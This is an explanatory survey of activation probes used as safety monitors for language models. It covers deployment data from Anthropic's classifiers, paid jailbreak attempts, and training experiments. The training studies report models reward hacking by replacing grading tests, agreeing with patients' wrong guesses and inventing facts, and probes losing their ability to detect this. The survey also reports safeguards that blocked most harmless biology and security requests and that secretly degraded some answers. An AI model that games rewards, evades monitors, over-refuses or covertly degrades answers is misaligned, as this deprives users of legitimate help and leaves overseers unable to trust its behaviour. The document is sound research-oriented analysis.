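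One version of the added text was an instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the meaningless labels A and B. A third was only an instruction to read the message carefully, and a fourth was an unrelated fact about the ocean. David and Fomin trained a separate probe for each version and tested it on datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests, leaving each dataset out of training in turn. The table shows the change from using no added text, averaged over nine datasets. AUROC is on a scale of 0 to 100.

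| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Qwen3.5 9B, AUROC | Gemma 4 12B, AUROC | Llama, recall at 1% false positives | Qwen, recall at 1% false positives | Gemma, recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
| "Read carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
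| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, asking for a classification improved AUROC about as much with meaningless labels as with real ones. But at a 1% false positive rate on Llama, recall rose from 31% to 51% when the instruction named the real classes and fell to 23% when it used the labels A and B. A designer who looked only at AUROC would miss this difference.

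The benefit depends on which classification the model is asked to make. On Llama, asking it to classify the message's grammar raised AUROC by 2.0 points, but asking it to classify the length lowered AUROC by 1.6. The type of probe also matters. David and Fomin also tested probes that combine activations from all positions, as Kramár and colleagues' do. At the main layer for Llama, the unrelated fact raised those probes' average AUROC by 1.5 points and naming the real classes raised it by 1.9, so most of their gain seems to come from adding any text at all.

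All the datasets contained only single-turn chat messages, so it is unknown whether an instruction would help with the multi-turn attacks that Kramár and colleagues' probes missed. The instruction improves the ranking but does not correct the threshold, so the designer still has to set one for the new scores.

### Batch size and numerical precision

A model's activations can vary with how the hardware runs the computation, even when the input and weights stay the same. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because computers round after each step, a different order slightly changes the result. Formats with fewer digits, such as the 16-bit bfloat16, round more coarsely than 32-bit formats.

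Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them at other batch sizes and precisions. For probes that read the last prompt token, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

Probes that read generated text were less consistent. At the 20th generated token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 points, but 2.76% of verdicts changed. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. If 14 of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and another 14 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 28 verdicts changed.

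Most of the changes in the probe's verdicts occurred because the probe was applied to different text. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. With bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of cases. The probe's verdict changed in 0.15% of cases where the recorded tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they differed.

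A gate that reads the prompt can therefore usually tolerate these changes. A gate that reads the answer might stop a response on one run and allow it on the next, which makes individual decisions hard to reproduce in an audit. Rankings barely changed, but the tasks tested were sentiment and spam, which are easy to classify. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they run at strict thresholds on harder inputs.

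Precision can also break a gate completely. When Khatri ran Gemma 3 4B in float16, another 16-bit format, some activations exceeded the largest number the format can store, and every activation at three of the four recorded layers became an invalid value. In most programming languages, testing whether an invalid value exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a gate that doesn't check for invalid values would never fire.

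### After a model update

Updating a model changes its weights, so the direction a probe uses may no longer have the same meaning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters or similar methods did so in 43% to 54%.

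Across all updates, AUROC fell this much for 57% of probes for private information but only 8% of probes that distinguish safe from unsafe prompts on a refusal benchmark. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still present in the model's activations but in a different direction.

A probe can remain useful even after larger changes in training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for detecting harmful requests transferred from four base models to two successors of each, one trained for chat and one trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes from base models transferred well at the tokens of the text being judged, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

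A probe may need a new threshold after a model update even if it still ranks prompts well. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured that rate again after 16 public model updates. The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In a second set of nine, which differed in both update type and prompt format, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these cases.

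Shire and Kim found much smaller changes in AUROC than Duan did. One likely reason is that their main comparisons used the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan included six layers throughout the model. The updates also differed.

Checking AUROC after an update is therefore not enough. In Shire and Kim's first set, a rule based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases, across layers, in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. When they instead ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimated the false positive rate from the mean and spread of the probe's scores, they caught 92% of these cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others. The spread matters because a wider spread puts more harmless prompts above the threshold even if the mean stays the same.

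Researchers have also tried to correct the activations before the probe reads them. Duan ran the same unlabeled texts through the old and new models and learned a transformation that maps the new activations onto the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the probe regained at least half of its lost AUROC, which was a lenient standard for success. When Shire and Kim tried two such transformations, the ranking remained good, but one transformation left the false positive rate far from its target in every case. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe each activation by its relation to a set of reference activations. That description may still hold after an update even if the activations change.

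The simplest repair for a probe that still ranks well is to choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim scored stored or fresh harmless prompts with the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% scored above it. This required no new labels and brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96% and 1.02% in their first set of comparisons. But the prompts must resemble current traffic. In an anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite, resetting the threshold restored the intended rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

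The number of harmless prompts limits how precisely the operator can reset the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten determine where a 1% threshold lies, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Resetting the threshold controls only false alarms. To measure how many dangerous requests the gate now misses, the operator must still run labeled dangerous examples through the updated model.

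## Measurements from deployed systems

Tests on stored data cannot show how a gate behaves on live traffic, where dangerous requests are rare and unlabeled. Only the company running the model can measure that, and few companies publish the results. The fullest public record is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic released in January 2026. It describes a safeguard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguard combines a linear probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier.

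### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

At every token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one vector h and computes w·h + b. Roughly 1.4% of attempts got past this probe when it was tested on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. Probes that read fewer layers missed more attempts.

To reduce spikes, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores, or logits, over 16 tokens during training. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, the probe keeps a moving average, so it stores one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

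The training labels posed a harder problem. Each exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training treats the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes its score towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the most suspicious positions the most weight:

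loss = Σ w_t·ℓ_t, with w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the smoothed score at token t, and ℓ_t is the usual logistic-regression loss at that token, computed against the label of the whole exchange. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores.

For example, if the first 100 positions of a harmful exchange score −3 and the next 100 score 3, the loss with equal weights is 1.55, nearly all of it from the harmless opening. The new weights reduce the loss to 0.06, because each position in the second half counts about 400 times as much as one in the first. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange of the same length, with ten positions at 3 and the rest at −3, the new weights raise the loss from 0.20 to 2.9. This larger penalty for a few high scores suits a gate that checks every token, since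 one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

### Escalation and the final score

The probe sends the exchanges it flags to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When both were set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe did almost as well as the classifier on the stored attacks. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so letting it refuse requests by itself would turn away more students and researchers.

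Escalation has a much smaller C than refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares escalation to passing a case to a manager.

The probe still has a say in the final decision, which depends on a weighted sum of the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the final score is −0.7 and the answer continues. If the classifier instead gives −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange.

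Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attack attempts, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. They chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

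### One month of Claude traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 110 escalations per flag. Even if every flag were correct and the second stage missed nothing, the probe's precision would be only 0.9%. That is tolerable because the probe only escalates exchanges and doesn't refuse them.

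Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues count all flagged queries, including harmful ones. Even if every flag were a mistake, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%. Precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because they don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were dangerous.

They also don't include an estimate of how many dangerous exchanges the system missed in this traffic, which would take a lot of work to produce. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges that the system had allowed and found nothing dangerous. The true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 300 per million. The system might then be missing 300 dangerous exchanges for every 500 it caught. Because the system ran in shadow mode, without affecting responses, the month's data also don't cover users who reword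 a request after a refusal.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first published system. The paper's comparison of four systems suggests a different view of the probe's contribution to refusals. The table lists computation relative to the oldest design, which is set at 100.

| System | Computation | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
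|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The system with a probe greatly reduced computation, but two of the systems without one refused slightly less. Anthropic's newer version of the oldest design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% happened without a probe. The comparison is rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. The main text also describes a month of shadow deployment, while an appendix attributes these rates to the first week after deployment.

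### Paid attempts to break the system

The last two columns come from red-teaming, in which Anthropic paid people to get around its safeguards, with rewards of up to $35,000. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Against the system with a probe, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No method worked on all eight questions.

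This system's rate of 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four, but it is based on a single discovery. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would uncover 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would uncover one or none about 12% of the time. The results are good evidence that this system is not much weaker than the earlier ones, but only slight evidence that it is stronger.

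A bounty can also miss what more skilled attackers would find. No participant broke the cascade of text classifiers on all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues also found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through however good the classifiers were.

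Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research group FAR.AI tested versions of the system, so some of the evidence on robustness comes from outside Anthropic. The traffic rates come only from Anthropic. Reproducing them would require access to both private conversations and Claude's activations, and no outside group appears to have had both.

### Computation and delay

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token. They count one multiplication and one addition for each number the probe reads, across 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each (2 × 46 × 4,096). The 4-billion-parameter classifier they compare it with needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many.

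In a cascade, the second stage therefore does nearly all the remaining computation. If escalated exchanges are of ordinary length, sending 5.5% of traffic to a classifier of that size adds an average of 440 million operations per token, more than 1,000 times what the probe uses. Raising the probe's threshold so that it escalates less traffic would save far more computation than simplifying the probe.

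The same reasoning explains the savings in the table. In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage read everything, used about 77% of the computation, and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Replacing the first stage with a probe leaves 23% of the computation. Cutting escalations from 10% to 5.5% reduces that to about 13%, roughly an eighth of the original, which matches the reported saving. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first published classifiers.

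Probes also add very little delay. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, September 2026) reports timings for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was a small neural network with 12.6 million parameters, much larger than a linear probe. It ran in under 1 millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The paper cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate guard models.

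The user's wait depends on the order of the steps as well as their speed. A guard model that screens the prompt has to finish before the main model starts, and one that screens the answer has to wait for the main model to finish. With 300 milliseconds of generation, 100 for each filter and 20 for each of two network trips, the user waits 540 milliseconds. A probe runs on the same machine while the main model generates, so the wait stays at about 300 milliseconds. These timings come from one fairly small model and leave out the second stage of a cascade, which can still delay the few exchanges that the probe escalates.

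Developers who serve models with vLLM can run probes through the plug-in from Ko and colleagues at IBM. Version 1, released in November 2026, reads and steers activations within the precompiled sequences of graphics-processor operations that vLLM runs. Ko and colleagues report that this design keeps the slowdown in generation small, but warn that reading too many layers or running heavy computations on them can slow the server considerably.

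### What Google discloses

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. But their detailed error rates come from test sets, and Google does not appear to have published how often the production probes fire or what happens when they do. Google (2026) also lists "conditional system instructions" among the protections around its models. An instruction that the system adds only under certain conditions would be a gated warning, but Google doesn't connect these instructions to probes in its description.

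A production cascade does not have to include a probe. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 start with a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns biology.

### Probes in later Claude models

Anthropic extended its probes to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported that the probes would flag possible misuse in real time and that Anthropic expected them to cause friction for legitimate security researchers. Cyber Security News reported that there were six new probes and that Anthropic might also block traffic it judged malicious.

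The most clearly documented newer use is in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the public version of a model that vetted partners can use with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use. The probe escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language model, and the system combines their results, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The card's overview refers only to classifiers for the safeguards covering biology, copying the model through its outputs, and AI development.

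The gate triggers a new kind of response. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. API developers get a refusal by default but can opt in to the same fallback. The fallback makes false alarms less harmful, because a weaker model's answer to a harmless request is usually better than none. Its benefit for dangerous requests depends on how much less the weaker model can do.

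Anthropic also reports the cyber safeguard's results on a benchmark for building software exploits. The safeguard fired in 407 of 410 attempts, a per-attempt recall above 99%, but it took an average of 27 turns to fire, so the model had often done a good deal of work by then.

Outside testing gave mixed results. About 100,000 attempts in a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak and only two successes on single tasks. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, including a probe trained for Opus 4.8, and they could not automate their attempts through the API. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's own safeguards and got past them on single questions within hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it through a long one.

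One safeguard in the original release resembled the gated steering of the benchmark experiments. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by mkotlikov, recounts that when a request concerned the development of frontier language models, the safeguard made Fable 5's answers less effective through altered prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning, without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry. By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the hidden change with a fallback to an Opus model. Hiding an intervention makes a gate's false alarms harder to detect, because users who receive a worse answer by mistake have no reason to complain.

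### False alarms and the people affected

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. That figure covers several safeguards and counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. If sessions averaged 20 requests and fallbacks were independent, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests triggered one.

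Many of these fallbacks were intentional false alarms. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably harmless, and did so more broadly than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguard, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In a later account of what the classifiers cover, Anthropic acknowledged that they still block a large fraction of low-risk security work.

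Fable 5 initially blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If all the requests it released were harmless, at most about 15% of the original fallbacks had been correct. Neither this announcement nor the one on redeployment mentions probes, so it is unclear how much a probe contributed to the false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, describes the same division into a public version with extra safeguards and a less restricted one.

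Fallback rates also don't measure what happened to users afterwards. Someone asking about a lab result may have got an adequate answer from the weaker model, reworded the question several times or given up. Anthropic could estimate part of this harm by measuring how often users rephrase a request or leave right after a fallback, but its announcements don't report this.

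## Experiments that train or select against the probe

Besides gating, a developer may want to use a working probe's score as a reward or penalty during training, or to pick the best of several outputs. Both uses could improve the model, but they could also make the probe less reliable as a gate.

### Why optimizing a probe's score can spoil the probe

A probe is an imperfect proxy for the condition it is supposed to detect. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) examined a lie-detecting probe by hand on one example. Its score depended heavily on whether a response was true, but also somewhat on features that merely tend to accompany lies.

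The next premise is that optimizing a proxy favors the cases the proxy gets wrong. Suppose a probe checks 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain an invented fact, and flags 160 of those 200 with no false alarms. Discarding the flagged answers leaves 840, of which 40, or about 5%, contain an invented fact the probe missed. Suppose the developer then trains the model on the remaining answers with a reward for detail, and each round of training doubles the ratio of answers with missed inventions to honest answers. After five rounds, 62% of answers contain an invented fact, and the probe flags almost none of them.

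A probe used as a training target may therefore stop working as a gate. This conclusion is tentative because the example assumes that the inventions the probe misses have something in common that the model can learn to reproduce, and that producing them earns more reward than answering honestly.

Zvi Mowshowitz draws a stricter conclusion. In a 2025 post quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to detect when a model misbehaves. The same worry applies to written reasoning. Google reported in October 2026 that an accidental penalty had made a model mention its shortcuts less, but did not show that the model took fewer.

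Training on a probe's score changes the model's weights, so it can change what the model writes and how its activations represent that text. Choosing among finished outputs doesn't change the weights, so it can only favor texts that the probe already misjudges. Users can also weaken a gate by adapting their inputs.

### A penalty whenever the probe fires

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a study of 670 training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Each of their three tasks had a flaw that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. In the coding task, the model's code could replace the tests that graded it. In a medical chat, the model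 earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In a biography task, detail counted double in the reward, so the model could raise its reward by inventing facts. They ran each set-up with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

The standard probe for the coding task was trained on datasets about deception and sycophancy, not on code written during training. At its threshold, it flagged 51% of hacks and 10% of other responses. Each flagged response lost 3 points, as many as a correct solution earned. All ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking, as did most runs with the penalty. The models trained with the penalty also solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model.

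Wong and colleagues also measured representation drift, the change in a probe's score on the same text when the activations come from the trained model instead of the original. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a negative drift means that the same text gets a lower, more innocent-looking score after training. For comparison, they built a second probe from the outputs of three unmonitored runs that had ended in hacking.

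| Probe used for the penalty | Reward hacking | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard probe | In most runs | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Probe trained on earlier hacks, same three seeds | In no run | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Probe trained on earlier hacks, seven new seeds | Suppressed | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The second probe suppressed hacking on the new seeds, but its scores drifted at least as much as the standard probe's. The drift disappeared only when the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied the second probe's training data. This would be hard to do in practice, because a company would have to let a large training run go wrong and then repeat it with the data in the same order.

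With the standard probe, hacks that the probe already missed became dominant first, and drift followed once hacking was common. Drift therefore didn't cause the initial failure, although someone who examined only the finished model might think it had.

In one run, training made the probe much worse at detecting hacks. The probe had a low threshold and at first fired on about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms because the model never learned to hack. Over 400 steps the firing rate fell almost to zero, which looked like a success. But when Wong and colleagues ran stored examples of hacks through the trained model, the probe's recall had dropped from 89% to 48%, a loss that nothing in the model's behavior during training had revealed.

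### Random errors and learnable ones

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels, to separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of the pattern of its mistakes. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved coding performance at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of similar or higher accuracy.

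The rewards explain part of this. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that compiles. When hacking takes off, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns 1.55 points on average. With a penalty of 3 points, hacking therefore pays better than an honest attempt by

1.95 − 3(t − f)

where t is the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. For the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, t − f is 0.8, so honest attempts pay better by 0.45 points. The break-even value is 0.65, which a monitor with random errors reaches at an accuracy of about 83%.

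The standard probe and the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy had nearly equal values of t − f (0.41 and 0.40), so both left a similar incentive to hack at the start of training. The main language-model judge had a value of 0.64, almost at break-even, but did no better than the simulated monitor. The pattern of errors can explain these results, but accuracy before training can't. If a monitor misses hacks at random, every hack is equally likely to lose points, but if it always misses one kind of hack, that kind earns the full 3.5 points and training makes it more common.

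Nobody can build the simulated monitors in practice, because they start from the true labels. But they show that a probe's recall on a test set of old hacks can be a poor predictor of its recall on the hacks that training will favor.

### How to apply a monitor during training

In the coding runs, increasing the penalty's share of the total reward reduced the number of runs that ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also made probe scores drift further downwards (−0.24). In the harshest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers.

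Wong and colleagues recommend dropping the flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. The remaining responses are then compared only with one another. Probe scores did not drift under this method, but hacks that the probe missed were still used for training. Even when they used the true labels to drop every successful hack, four of ten runs ended in hacking, because failed hacking attempts and correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data.

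They therefore advise pairing this method with a low threshold, so that it also removes borderline cases. They also advise training probes on data from the task itself where feasible, using stronger language models as judges, and testing whether a monitor's errors persist under training. Hacking was less common on easier coding problems, where 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the hard set, presumably because honest work succeeded more often.

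They applied this advice in the medical chat and lowered the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the rate of a model trained without the flaw, while losing only 1.2 points of performance. The probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65, and at the chosen threshold it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of other responses. It would be unusable as a refusal gate, but here a false alarm only discards one training example, so C is small.

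The improved probe method worked less well on the biography task, where it lowered hacking by only 9 points, while a stronger language-model judge lowered it by 86. The probe's recall fell from 68% before training to about 30% on the hacks that emerged. No method in the study eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

### Scoring the text with a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues, whose monitor prompts Gemma to reconsider suspect claims, also used probes as rewards and found no such decay. One probe scored the model's retractions and another scored its corrections. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic.

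The trained model generated the text, and the reward probes scored the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed that text. The score therefore depended only on the text, so training could not raise it by changing how the trained model represented the same words. The reward did not use the monitoring probes.

After 360 training steps, the researchers tested whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. The probes chose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim, once using activations from the original model and once using activations from the trained one. The shares of properly corrected and retracted claims were essentially the same, so the probes still ranked responses correctly. This result, from only one seed, suggests that a system could use the probes after training without also keeping a frozen copy of the original model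 in memory.

Such a reward is appealing because it is cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They caution that the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimization. The success rate for corrections was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how long the reward stays useful.

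*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used a frozen copy of the probe to discourage reasoning models from writing more steps after they have settled on an answer. Responses with a high probe score received no reward. On programming problems, the share of responses that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, a drop of 72%. A GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores found padding in 51% of responses before training and 27% after, a drop of about half. Padding therefore did fall, but the probe's figure may overstate the improvement, as the proxy argument predicts. The two measures also define padding somewhat differently, which could explain part of the gap.

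In the audit, the original probe perfectly separated padded from unpadded responses before, during and after training. But its AUROC on ordinary held-out data was 0.928, so the audit probably used easier cases and could have missed a moderate decline in the probe's performance.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

Best-of-N selection has the model write N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 32 responses then has an average score of about 2.9, half of it from quality and half from error. The best of 256 averages about 4.0, again half from each. In this case more selection keeps improving quality, but the score rises twice as much as quality does. If a few bad responses get extremely high scores, a larger N makes selecting one of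 them more likely, and quality can fall.

Prasad and colleagues tested selection on the original Gemma, without any training. For each hallucination they drew up to 256 responses, took a majority vote on whether to correct or retract the claim, and kept the response with the highest probe score. The share of successful responses, as judged by Gemini, was highest with 256 responses, where it was nearly 15 points higher than when Gemma graded its own responses in words. The probes' errors therefore did not reverse the gains with up to 256 responses.

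Selection puts less pressure on the probe than training does. The best of 256 responses is something the original model would write about once in 256 attempts, whereas training can make the model produce text it would almost never have written before. Selection also can't cause representation drift. But a selected response will nearly always pass a gate that uses the same probe, so checking it requires another signal.

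### What could explain the different results

Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model may explain why the probes lasted in two of the studies. Wong and colleagues instead read the activations of the model they were training, as a gate in ordinary use would. But a frozen copy would not have prevented the first failure in the coding runs, because the hacks that took over already had low probe scores on the original model.

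Incentives may matter more. In the coding task, hacking earned more reward than honest work, and the untrained model solved only about 20% of the problems. Prasad and colleagues' reward gave no credit for inventing facts, and withdrawing a claim is fairly easy. Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that training tends to find whatever is easiest to learn. If so, a probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behavior is to learn.

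Training against a probe can also fail without a competing reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that used probes as the only signal for better behavior, plus a term that kept the model close to its original answers on ordinary prompts. The training adjusted the weights directly to lower the probe's output, which applies more precise pressure than a reward does. With a fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero but the model kept giving harmful answers. Refitting the probe after every update made harmful answers much rarer. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, a model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

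Regular refitting did not push the models in these experiments towards representations that no probe can read. Nanda had worried that it could, which would make it especially dangerous. New probes trained from scratch after the training runs had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The runs were fairly short, and the paper leaves stronger optimization as an open question. The resulting behavior was also not quite what a developer would want, because the models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright and a large share of their responses was disrupted text.

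The probes also differed in quality. Prasad and colleagues trained theirs on the kind of text they would later grade, while Wong and colleagues' standard probe had to transfer from other datasets. None of these studies trained the same model on the same task both with and without a frozen copy, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. Based on the timing in the coding runs, I think incentives and blind spots contribute more than drift, but that evidence comes from one small model.

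### When a low score means little

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows why a falling probe score is not enough to establish that training against the probe worked. Zhou and Tao trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems in which it could earn the reward by passing one visible test without solving the problem. They used each of three monitors as a penalty in three training runs. One monitor was an activation probe, and the other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. On stored examples, the monitors had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78.

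The probe's score was about one billionth from the first recorded step, yet 95% to 97% of the final responses in the three runs that used it were hacks. The cause was an engineering mismatch, so the result is not evidence about whether models learn to evade probes. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the model's code, but the training software read it after an additional exchange about whether the model had answered truthfully. The score was always near zero at that position, so the penalty had almost no effect. Running a few known hacks through the training software beforehand would show whether the score responds to them.

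The other two monitors worked as designed, but their scores didn't show how much hacking occurred. The final median score was zero in all six runs, while the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. Changing only the random seed could shift hacking from occasional to near-constant. For one monitor, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that the same reading can occur with both. Hidden tests that played no part in the reward distinguished the runs. Similarly, a gate may rarely fire after training because the behavior it targets has become rare or because the probe no longer detects it.

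### Keeping one probe out of training

A common proposal is to train with some probes and reserve others for checking the result. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests that tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas the final check can use slower, more thorough methods because it happens only once, before release. The essay acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent information could fail together.

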